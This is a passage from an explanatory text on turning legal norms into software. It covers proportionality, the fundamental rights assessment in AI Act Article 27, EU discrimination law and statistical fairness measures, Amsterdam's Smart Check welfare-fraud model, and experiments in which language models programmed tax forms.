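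The ministry could also require the notice to list every route to the discount and the result for each. But a designer is unlikely to think of this before learning of the fault. Consultation offers the best chance of finding it early, since an adviser who helps pensioners with their bills would probably have asked what happens to widows on low incomes.

### The proportionality test, stage by stage

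Rights such as privacy can conflict with other rights and with public aims. Courts use the proportionality test to decide whether a limit on a right is acceptable. Under Article 52 of the Charter, the limit must also have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact.

Suppose the same city wants to use electricity meter readings to find claimants who say they live alone but have a partner at home. In a pilot with 10,000 claimants, the program finds 150 undeclared partners but also leads the city to send an investigator to 400 people who do live alone. In a comparable group, a letter asking claimants to confirm who lives with them finds 120 undeclared partners.

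The test first requires a legitimate aim. Preventing benefit fraud is a legitimate aim, but discouraging people from claiming what they are owed is not. Statistics cannot make an aim legitimate, although internal documents may show which aim the city really had.

The measure must also be suitable, meaning that it contributes to the aim. Measurement helps most with this requirement. If the program had found no more partners than a random selection of claimants would have, the city would have to abandon it at this stage.

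Next, the measure must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim equally well. The pilot's figures, 120 against 150, don't settle this, because the result depends on how strictly a judge reads "equally well". A strict judge will find that the letter falls short, while one who accepts roughly the same effect may reject the program at this step. The comparison also covers only the alternatives that someone thought of testing.

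A measure that has passed the earlier tests can still be excessive. The city has to weigh 30 additional cases of fraud against the surveillance of 10,000 homes and 400 unwarranted visits. It can count all of these, but they have no common unit. An economist could put a price on each visit, but choosing the price would require the same judgement.

Legislators face this difficulty too. The European Union's 2026 amendment of the AI Act banned AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The ban limits freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but legislators drew it narrowly, as the preamble explains. It covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and providers of systems with other purposes need only take "reasonable and adequate" precautions. On how the competing rights were finally weighed, the preamble concludes only that the limits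 are proportionate. Few people would disagree in this case, but a developer could not derive a method for balancing rights from that conclusion.

The outcome of the test can become a requirement, such as "Send the letter first" or "Delete meter readings after 30 days", but the weighing behind it does not. If the city later finds 145 partners by sending a better letter, the case for reading meters becomes much weaker, but the program will keep reading them. To notice the change, the city needs a record of the figures it relied on and a date for reviewing them.

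### Deciding whether to build the system

A specification is the wrong place to decide whether a system should exist, because it describes a system that is going to be built. *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a primer for the Council of Europe, places this decision in project planning, before a team invests any resources in development.

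Aizenberg and van den Hoven give an example of what can get lost if nobody asks about it. A university wants to replace its academic counsellors with an algorithm that recommends courses. The algorithm may well match courses to a student's grades and specialisation, but a counsellor also draws out interests the student had not considered and offers support when the student is anxious. Requirements based only on the recommendations would omit this help, and software that lacked it would still pass all its tests. The university might decide to automate part of the work and leave the conversations with students to the counsellors.

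Aizenberg and van den Hoven accept that sometimes no design will satisfy the important norms. The hierarchy then shows which rights the system would fail to support, and they conclude that the designers should reject AI for that purpose. They compare this with cars and bridges, which also must meet standards before anyone may use them. The comparison slightly overstates the safeguard, because a bridge inspector can refuse approval, while the team that applies Design for Values usually works for the organisation that wants the system.

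### The impact assessment in Article 27

From December 2027, the AI Act will require some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, unless the system is used in critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. An ordinary company that ranks job applicants with AI does not have to do the assessment, even though the software is high-risk.

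RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, an unofficial copy of the amended Article 27, lists six elements. The right-hand column below uses the example of a hypothetical city that uses a learned model to select housing allowance claims for investigation.

| The assessment must describe | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | The model scores new claims, and a caseworker examines the highest 5% |
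| How long and how often | Every working day for two years |
| Who is likely to be affected | Claimants and their families, especially those with irregular incomes |
| The specific risks of harm to them | A wrongly delayed payment leads to rent arrears |
| How people will oversee the system | The caseworker can clear any claim |
| What happens if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | The city pays the arrears, and a named office handles complaints |

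The deployer has to update the assessment when any of this changes. It must also send the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, using a template from the EU's AI Office. The article does not require the deployer to wait for the authority's approval.

The list in Article 27 omits several questions from the design method and the proportionality test: whether a less intrusive method would be enough, whether the benefits justify the harm, and what the people affected think. It also does not specify which rights to consider. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) counts 23 rights that the Act identifies and argues that AI can affect others as well. A public body can, and probably should, add the missing questions itself.

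A deployer may also do the assessment after the provider has finished the product, when the design is harder to change. If the city discovers only then that the model cannot produce reasons for selecting a claim, it can cancel the purchase, ask the supplier for changes or give an overly favourable answer in the assessment. If the city did the assessment before the call for tenders, it could put the duty to give reasons into the contract.

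### How organisations assess rights in practice

No deployer has yet had to complete an assessment under Article 27, so the evidence concerns how organisations already assess risk. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, FRA carried out 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts about systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The systems covered asylum, education, employment, policing and prisons, and public benefits. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some also looked for bias.

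They often overlooked the right closest to their work. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in public benefits mentioned the right to social security. In law enforcement, nobody mentioned the presumption of innocence, although one system estimated whether a report to the police was false.

These findings call for some caution because the law enforcement group included only one provider and two deployers, and people may consider a right without naming it in an interview. Several interviewees working on public benefits, for example, referred indirectly to good administration when they talked about explaining decisions. But the interviewers also prompted people about particular rights, and the answers were not always more reassuring. A provider of software that detects asylum seekers' dialects saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later acknowledged that the software's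 evidence could influence the asylum decision.

The interviews are also relevant to the right to reasons. Two deployers of a tool that searches for information about asylum seekers' countries of origin said applicants do not learn that it is used. An applicant can object on appeal that the authority missed a relevant source, but not that the tool failed to find it. At a school that used AI to assess children's reading, a letter told parents that the analyses were "completely objective", and there was no formal way to complain about the results. In discussions with members of the public, a participant from Spain who had not known about a police system asked, "how am I going to know how to complain?"

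Interviewees relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks, but FRA warns that people tend to accept a system's output too readily. One provider and deployer in public benefits also said that a person might just press the button and accept the suggestion.

The interviews took place before the 2026 amendment. According to *AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by the civic freedoms non-profit ECNL, some in industry wanted the amendment to abolish the assessment, and there was a risk during the negotiations that the GDPR's data protection assessment would in effect replace it. The final text keeps the assessment mandatory but lets deployers refer to relevant parts of the data protection assessment. This avoids duplicate work, but it may also encourage the habit FRA found of treating data protection as if it were the whole subject.

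Some organisations will avoid the assessment because their provider has classified the system as not high-risk. The Act allows this for systems on its list of high-risk uses if they only perform, for instance, a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The provider makes this judgement itself, and people FRA interviewed about the same system sometimes classified it differently. The provider must still register the exemption in an EU database, but ECNL reports that the amendment removed the justification from the database entry, which makes a doubtful claim harder to challenge.

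### The objection that assessments become paperwork

Critics fear that deployers will fill in the template and change nothing. Riehle, summarising FRA's report for eucrim, a journal on European criminal law, notes that self-assessments are often insufficient because of knowledge gaps and the potential for minimal compliance. Article 27 makes this plausible because the deployer judges a system it already wants to use, and an answer such as "A caseworker reviews every result" would fit almost any product. Assessment also does not guarantee action. One employer told FRA that measuring bias by gender and age had raised awareness but led to no new measures.

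FRA replies that assessing rights leads to better technology and more trust, but its interviews did not measure the performance of any system, so they give little support for this claim. A better reply is one of its examples, in which asking how a system would affect a particular group led to changes in the product. A deployer of a reading assessment realised that the software might underrate children who spoke another language at home, because they did not know some of the words and references. The deployer asked the provider to change the texts and to let teachers register children who were learning the language as a second one.

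A template can prompt that question in organisations where nobody would otherwise ask it. Some interviewees wanted one. An expert who helps organisations assess their systems described a questionnaire covering 50 fundamental rights. Its first questions cover what the system does and in what context, so that the client can quickly exclude irrelevant rights.

The assessment is more likely to affect the software if each answer refers to a requirement and a test. It is easy to write "Claimants can complain" about any system, but harder to report that "24 of 30 claimants found the planted error in the notice" without building the notice and trying it with claimants.

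FRA considers self-assessment adequate only when combined with independent oversight. Article 77 of the AI Act gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documentation kept under the Act when they need it for their work, and in certain situations lets them request technical tests of a system. But some data protection authorities struggle to find the resources for their existing duties, and a deployer that expects nobody to read its assessment has little reason to write it carefully.

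## Equality law and statistical measures of fairness

Some of the organisations that FRA interviewed did test their systems for bias. They had many formulas to choose from, because engineers have tried harder to express equality in numbers than any other legal value. But Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies how to measure bias. Providers and standards committees therefore have to choose a measure, and a court may later find discrimination that the measure missed.

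### Direct and indirect discrimination

Under EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than a person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. It does not require hostile intent, and only exceptions written into the law can excuse it. Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. An employer or agency can justify such a rule if it passes the proportionality test. For example, the EU's Court of Justice examined a rule that police recruits had to be at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule did not mention sex, but it needed a justification because it excluded far more women than men.

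A developer who deletes "sex" and "ethnic origin" from a model's inputs therefore avoids only the most obvious kind of direct discrimination. Other inputs can act as proxies, revealing the deleted characteristic indirectly. The Court treats discrimination because of pregnancy as direct sex discrimination, since pregnancy is inseparable from sex. It did not find the same link between country of birth and ethnic origin when a lender demanded extra identification from an EU citizen born outside the EU. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, conclude that the Court has not always distinguished direct from indirect discrimination consistently. The distinction matters because indirect discrimination is far easier to justify.

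A recent Danish case shows how hard it is to predict what courts will count as discrimination. Denmark requires housing associations to reduce the share of public family housing in certain areas. One criterion for these areas is that "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half of the residents for five years, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-417/23* (2025). The Advocate General, who advises the Court, considered this direct ethnic discrimination, as EU Law Analysis (2026) reports. The judges ruled only that the law may be ethnic discrimination, depending on the circumstances, and left the Danish court to decide, according to Agence Europe's *Public housing in Denmark*.

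### What a court has to decide

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) studied European case law to find out whether a developer could turn it into a test. A claimant must show that a protected group suffers, or is likely to suffer, a particular disadvantage compared with others in a similar situation. The defendant must then disprove or justify that disadvantage.

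The court has to decide who belongs in each group before anyone can compare them, and this depends on whom the disputed rule applies to. The Court of Justice once rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the rule applied to all of Germany. With software, it may be unclear whom the rule applies to. If Amazon filters job applications with an algorithm, the comparison could include everyone who might have seen the advertisement, everyone who applied, or only the applicants with the required qualifications. The same decisions can produce different results depending on which group is used.

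The Court does not recognise discrimination that arises only from a combination of characteristics. An Irish lecturer's civil partner could not receive a survivor's pension because the couple had not formed their partnership before the lecturer turned 60, which Irish law had not allowed them to do. The lecturer argued that the rule discriminated against him as an older gay man. The Court held that if a rule discriminates neither by age nor by sexual orientation, the two together cannot make it discriminatory. A developer who tests a model on black women separately may therefore find a disadvantage that the Court would not recognise as discrimination.

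The law sets no fixed threshold for the size of the disadvantage either. Judges use phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more", and only occasionally mention figures. In one case it was enough that 80% of the people affected were women. In another, an adviser to the Court thought that 60% would probably be far too little. The best-known figures come from *Seymour-Smith*, a 1999 case about a British rule that employees needed two years in a job before they could complain of unfair dismissal. In the workforce, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The Court did not think the percentage of women was considerably smaller.

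The rule excluded 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women, so women were about 38% more likely to lose the protection. A developer who compares the shares of people who fail will therefore describe a much larger gap than one who compares the shares who pass.

Justification is just as hard to determine in advance, because the outcome of the proportionality test depends on the facts of each case. Weerts and colleagues note that a company proves little by showing that its model is accurate if the data are biased. If managers used to reject good female applicants, for example, a model that predicts those rejections perfectly will misjudge those applicants too.

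Claimants do not always need statistics. In a German case about preference for applicants who had done military service, the judges could see without statistics that women would be disadvantaged, because only men had to serve. Such intuition works for rules that people can read, but a rejected applicant cannot see who else an algorithm rejected, and a judge cannot recognise a suspicious rule among thousands of numerical weights. Wachter and colleagues therefore expect statistics to become much more important, though they oppose basing the decision on statistics alone.

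### A statistic for judges

Wachter and colleagues call the courts' approach "contextual equality" and regard its flexibility as deliberate. How courts judge a case depends on the kind of harm, the group's history and the society in which the case arises. If developers fixed those judgments in code, they would take over choices that, in the authors' view, only judges and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to make.

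They propose instead that systems routinely produce a standard set of figures, which would give developers an early warning and both sides in court the same evidence. They start from a remark in *Seymour-Smith* that the best approach is to compare the proportions of men who can and cannot meet a condition with the same proportions for women. Judges have often ignored this advice and looked at only one side of the comparison.

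Let D be the protected group's share of the people who lose out, and A its share of the people who benefit. Wachter and colleagues find two tests in the case law:

| Test | Sign of possible discrimination |
|---|---|
| Demographic disparity | D > A |
| Negative dominance | D > 50% > A |

The tests give the same result when the protected group is half the population, as in the early cases about women, but they differ sharply for minorities. Suppose a company has 100 white and 10 black employees and refuses a bonus to all the black ones. It can pass the negative dominance test by also refusing the bonus to 10 white employees, because black employees are then no longer a majority of those who lose out. Demographic disparity would remain until the company had refused the bonus to all 100 white employees. The paper reasonably rejects negative dominance because it gives smaller minorities less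 protection.

A later case supports Wachter and colleagues. A German dialysis provider paid overtime supplements only to staff who worked more than full-time hours. Women were 85% of its part-time staff but also 68% of its full-time staff, according to Kliemt.blog (2024), so there was demographic disparity without negative dominance. In *KfH Kuratorium für Dialyse und Nierentransplantation* (2024), the Court of Justice left the final assessment to the German judges, who found unlawful indirect discrimination. However, according to Bird & Bird's *German Federal Labour Court on discrimination in overtime bonuses*, the judges cited the share of women among part-time staff, which is the one-sided comparison that Wachter and colleagues criticise.

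Their own proposal, conditional demographic disparity, makes the comparison separately for people who share a relevant attribute. The classic example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. In a published subset of six departments, women were 46% of the rejected applicants but 32% of those admitted.

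The gap disappears within departments. The least selective of the six departments admitted 62% of its male applicants and 82% of its female applicants, but only 108 women applied, compared with 825 men. The most selective admitted 6% of men and 7% of women, and similar numbers of each applied. In an average weighted by department size, women make up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected. The overall gap arose mainly because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

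Someone still has to decide whether "department" is a fair attribute to use. It seems fair for testing whether admissions staff favoured men, but less fair if the university gave more places to the subjects that men preferred. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of attributes to the courts. They also warn against searching every combination of attributes, because some groups will show a gap by chance.

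### Replies to the proposal

Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, tried the statistic on three standard datasets, including one on criminal defendants. They trained models with and without a fairness constraint and found that the constraint performed differently on each dataset. They concluded, in agreement with Wachter and colleagues, that legal fairness depends on the case and on the justification offered. They call their results preliminary, and no judge assessed them.

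Grazioso and colleagues warn that comparing only people who share an attribute can hide a disparity if that attribute is itself a proxy for the protected characteristic. Suppose a benefits model flags people who have moved house often, and migrants in the city move more than others. Comparing only people with the same number of addresses could make the gap between migrants and others disappear, even though the address rule caused it. An agency accused of discrimination would have a strong incentive to choose that attribute.

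Weerts and colleagues go further and doubt that any single measure or threshold can represent the law. They cite an Austrian dispute about a cut to large pensions, which mostly affected men. The Advocate General did not see this as a problem, because men on average still earned more and held more management posts, so the cut did not deepen an existing inequality. A judge who reasons this way would distinguish a ten-point gap against men from the same gap against women, which a formula would treat identically.

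They also object that some software may close a gap by taking a benefit away from the better-off group instead of extending it to the others. This makes the numbers equal, but the Court of Justice has held that people who suffered discrimination should receive the same advantages as the favoured group. A developer who checks only the fairness score would not notice which method the software had used.

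Wachter and colleagues defend the law's flexibility, while *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) treats the lack of a black-and-white rule as a weakness. Both have a point, because flexibility suits judges but developers need a threshold in advance. As Wachter and colleagues show, developers cannot get one from the case law. Judges will never review most of the thresholds that developers choose.

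There is wide support for a more modest use of the measures, which is to identify risks. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a study of fairness monitoring in hiring, considers them valuable for this purpose, but notes that a court may find discrimination in a system that scores well, and that a disadvantage may be lawful if the employer can justify it. According to Grazioso and colleagues, a statistical disparity may also be enough for a court to presume discrimination, which the defendant then has to disprove.

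### Three measures that cannot all be equal

Suppose a system checks applications from two groups of 1,000 people each and flags those it classifies as likely to contain errors. In group A, 100 applications contain errors. The system flags 60 of those and 90 of the other 900. In group B, 50 applications contain errors. The system flags 30 of those and 95 of the other 950.

In the formulas below, true positives (TP) are flagged applications with errors, and false positives (FP) are flagged applications without errors. False negatives (FN) are unflagged applications with errors, and true negatives (TN) are unflagged applications without errors.

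| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 150 / 1,000 = 15% | 125 / 1,000 = 12.5% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 90 / 900 = 10% | 95 / 950 = 10% |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 40 / 100 = 40% | 20 / 50 = 40% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 60 / 150 = 40% | 30 / 125 = 24% |

The error rates are the same in both groups, and someone with a correct application has a 10% chance of a needless investigation in either one. But a flag is right 40% of the time in group A and only 24% of the time in group B, so an investigator who trusts flags equally in both groups will suspect too many people in group B.

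The reason is the base rate, the share of applications that really contain errors. If *p* is the base rate, precision follows from it and the error rates:

```
precision = p × (1 − FNR) / [p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR]
```

FNR is the false negative rate and FPR is the false positive rate. For group A this gives 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40%. For group B it gives 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.095), or 24%. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their results must differ unless the system never flags a correct application.

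Equalising precision would leave the groups with different false positive rates. To reach 40% precision in group B while still finding the same 30 errors, the system could wrongly flag only 45 people there instead of 95. The false positive rate in group B would fall to 4.7%, and people with correct applications in group A would be more than twice as likely to be investigated as those in group B. Equalising flag rates would require the system to flag 25 more applications in group B, where it has missed only 20 errors, so at least five more people would be wrongly flagged.

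This conflict lay behind an American dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. Grazioso and colleagues explain that both claims can be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

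Weerts and colleagues point out that each measure rests on a different idea of equality. Equal flag rates make sense if the recorded differences between groups are wrong or result from an injustice that the system should not repeat. Requiring equal error rates assumes that the recorded outcomes are a fair basis for treating people differently. Equal precision, or more generally scores that mean the same for everyone, concerns how far officials can believe a flag, not how the burden is spread across groups. None of the formulas can show whether the records are right. If investigators have searched one group more thoroughly, they will have found more errors there, and the base rate will reflect their habits as well as the applicants' conduct.

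### How Amsterdam defined fairness

Amsterdam faced this choice when it built Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. Work began in 2019, and the city was cautious because a national scandal over childcare benefits had shown the harm a discriminatory risk model could do. It consulted outside experts, chose a type of model that people can inspect, and gave journalists the code and documentation when they asked. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the journalists' tests. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so its staff ran the tests and returned totals. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

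Previously, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's selection, reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that were justified. Employees would still investigate and decide.

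The model used 15 input variables, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background. The model turned the 15 inputs into a score and flagged every application above 0.56. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labelled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation.

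The city measured fairness by what Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, which is the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by everyone in the group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected a comparison based on precision because it considered precision a measure of efficiency, not of the effect on vulnerable groups.

The choice mattered, as the figures for the first model show.

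| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Precision | 60.40% | 66.67% |
| False positive share (the city's choice) | 13.70% | 17.68% |

By three of these measures non-Dutch applicants were worse off. By precision Dutch applicants were, because a flag against them was more often wrong.

Unlike the false positive rate, the city's measure divides by all applicants, including those whose applications did need investigating. The figures in the table imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data, and 47% of the Dutch ones, needed investigating. If the city had brought both groups to a false positive share of 14%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would still have had a 35% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one. A court would probably care more about this difference than about whether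 the same share of each group was needlessly investigated, since an innocent applicant would compare herself with other innocent applicants.

### The first model and its correction

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. Although the model left out nationality and sex, it was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, the Pulitzer Center reports.

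The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data. Suppose the records contain 100 people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whom were worth investigating, and 100 people with a Western nationality, 50 of whom were. The data scientists could count each of the 60 as slightly less than one person and each of the other 40 as slightly more, and do the reverse for the Western group, until both groups appear to have 55 cases worth investigating. The model would then be less likely to use inputs associated with a non-Western nationality as signs of error. The city changed the weights only for nationality.

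On the earlier applications, the correction almost eliminated the gap in the city's measure but substantially widened the gap in precision. Full-time parents, who had already been more likely to be wrongly flagged, were now at an even greater disadvantage compared with other applicants. Lighthouse Reports compares this to whack-a-mole and calls the trade-off between measures mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, whereas reweighting mostly moves mistakes from one group to another. But it is mathematically impossible to close all the gaps while the model makes mistakes and the base rates differ.

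### The benefit recipients' council

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, first heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer variables and drop age. But the members still opposed the project after two more meetings. In March 2022 they wrote that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. They called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

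The formula for precision gives their argument some support. If 3% of applications are fraudulent and a system has the same error rates as in the example above, only about 16% of its flags will be right, so the city would investigate more than five people to find one fraud. But Smart Check also looked for serious errors, so the share of justified flags would have been higher.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported the idea. He said there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system and that its members feared another scandal. This explains their opposition but does not address their objections. The city gave a better answer in its public Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, where it argued that the model was proportionate because it could select applications more accurately than staff, so fewer people would face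 an unnecessary investigation. Internal tests had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy.

The city asked how the model compared with its caseworkers, while the council asked whether scoring every applicant was acceptable when so few commit fraud. Better accuracy is relevant to both questions but answers only the first, and the city's answer to that question depended on a prediction it had not yet tested on live applications.

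Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected that reweighting might help migrants as a whole while the model still treated migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, unfairly. Testing every combination is impossible in practice because the groups soon become too small for reliable figures.

### The live pilot

The city used the corrected model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, nearly 1,600 in total, according to Lighthouse Reports. The bias returned, but mostly against the opposite groups. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and they were about as likely to find something as when caseworkers chose whom to investigate.

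In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. De Koning and others had wanted about another year to improve it, but he conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

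### A technical failure and an open legal dispute

The technical failure was partly due to the training data. More than half of the cases in it deserved investigation, so the model greatly overestimated how often ordinary applications contain errors. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations but would not necessarily have removed the bias.

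The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The next set of applicants may have differed from the set the city used to correct the model, and chance may also have played a part. Suppose that 800 men and 800 women applied, and that the model wrongly flagged 100 of the men and 122 of the women, or 22% more women than men. A gap at least this large would appear about one time in nine even if the model treated both sexes alike. The pilot therefore showed more clearly that the city had no proof of fairness than which group the model would disadvantage in the long run.

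None of this settles whether Smart Check was unlawful. The relative gap between women and men was smaller than the 38% in *Seymour-Smith*, which the Court did not consider large, but a home visit by an investigator is a different kind of harm from losing the right to bring a claim. It is also uncertain which EU rules would apply. As Wachter and colleagues explain, the directive on equality between women and men at work extends to social security but not to the wider welfare system. According to a presentation by ERA, the Academy of European Law, the directive on racial equality covers social protection but not differences in treatment based on nationality. Member states can offer more protection, and the EU Charter may apply where an agency processes personal data under the GDPR.

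The Danish housing case makes the nationality figures more significant. If "non-Western" can amount to a category of ethnic origin, the first model's bias against people with non-Western nationalities may have been ethnic discrimination, even though the city recorded it under nationality. The correction also raises a legal question, because the developers used nationality to decide how much weight to give each training case. Weerts and colleagues compare a related technique, setting a separate threshold for each group, with employment quotas, which the Court of Justice allows only if they are flexible. Reweighting is less direct, and it is unclear how a court would treat it.

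The council's objection would have applied even if Smart Check had flagged every group equally. The system would still have scored every applicant to find a small number of frauds, and a court would still have had to decide whether that was proportionate. De Zwart suggested using the technology to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply.

Amsterdam still had a legal problem after it stopped the pilot. It went back to having caseworkers make the selections, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Equality law applies to caseworkers as well as to software, and an applicant who challenged the caseworkers' selections could cite the city's own figures. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but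 has postponed it several times.

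## Language models as translators and readers of legal norms

In Amsterdam and in the bankruptcy experiment, people turned the legal norm into software. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of that work. A developer can have a model write code that then decides cases without the model, or leave the norm in ordinary language and have a model apply it to each case. The choice determines who interprets the law and whether that happens once or in every case.

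### From a tax form to a program

Tax forms are a natural place to start because they consist of numbered lines, many of which follow from other lines by arithmetic. They are still expensive to program. The US tax authority's Direct File system cost $16 million and took more than two years to build, according to Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, who had language models program 26 tax forms automatically. Their system works in five steps:

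1. A script finds every line on the form and creates an empty function for it.
2. The model receives the form, the official instructions and the empty functions, and writes the calculation for each line.
3. The system runs the program on sample tax returns that already contain the right figure for every line, and compares the results.
4. Where a line differs, the model rewrites that function, and the system runs the samples again until everything matches.
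5. The researchers freeze the program and test it on returns that played no part in the repair.

One of the lines limits the deduction for state and local taxes. For most taxpayers in 2025 the limit is $40,000, minus 30% of any income above $500,000, but never less than $10,000. In simplified form:

```
reduced = 40000 - 0.30 × max(0, income - 500000)
limit   = max(reduced, 10000)
```

Someone with an income of $550,000 can therefore deduct up to $25,000.

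When OpenAI's GPT-6 worked out the 2025 returns directly from the instructions, without writing a program, it got 38% of them entirely right, or 66% if it could search the web. With the full system, which includes checking and repairing a program, it got all the 2025 returns and all 51 held-out 2024 returns right. Most of the gain came from writing a program, since GPT-6's first program, before any repair, already got 95% of the 2025 returns and all of the 2024 returns right. Other models needed the repairs more on the 2025 returns.

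| Model | Direct answers with web search | First program | After ordinary debugging | After line-by-line repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

Both Claude models did better with ordinary debugging, in which the model revises its program after seeing test results but the system does not point it to the faulty line. The direct answers and the programs also seem to cover slightly different sets of returns, since 66% matches 33 of 50 returns and 17.5% matches 7 of 40.

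GPT-5.5's repaired program scored only 35% on the 2024 returns, mainly because one line, which calculates the refund, was wrong. Every taxpayer who was due a refund got a wrong result.

Forms are also easier than statutes. Han and colleagues chose them because the tax authority writes them for ordinary taxpayers and has already settled most questions of interpretation. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) used an edited, unambiguous version of nine sections of the US tax code. They gave models from 2025 a hundred invented cases and asked them to work out the tax due, either directly or by writing a program in Prolog, the language used in the 1986 nationality project. If the program did not run, they counted the case as unanswered.

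| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3, program | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-5, direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5, program | 53 | 13 | 34 |

When GPT-5 wrote programs, it got fewer cases right but also fewer wrong, because it left more unanswered. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Jurayj and colleagues priced an unanswered case at $270, the average American's cost of filing, and a wrong one at the resulting overpayment or penalty. By this measure, o3's average cost per case fell from about $6,400 to $47 when it wrote programs.

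### Code that runs and misstates the law

The 15 wrong programs by o3 and the 13 by GPT-5 ran normally and produced an amount of tax. These are silent errors, in which the code runs and reads well but encodes a different rule from the one in the law, so the developer doesn't get the warning that a crash would give.

In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) asked a January 2024 version of GPT-4 to translate four sentences into a formal notation for duties and permissions. One sentence required anyone without a tie, and anyone blond, to leave the room. The model also wrote four tests and a function to check individual people.

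| Person | Tie | Blond | Must leave under the rule | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Bob | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Charlie | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diana | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

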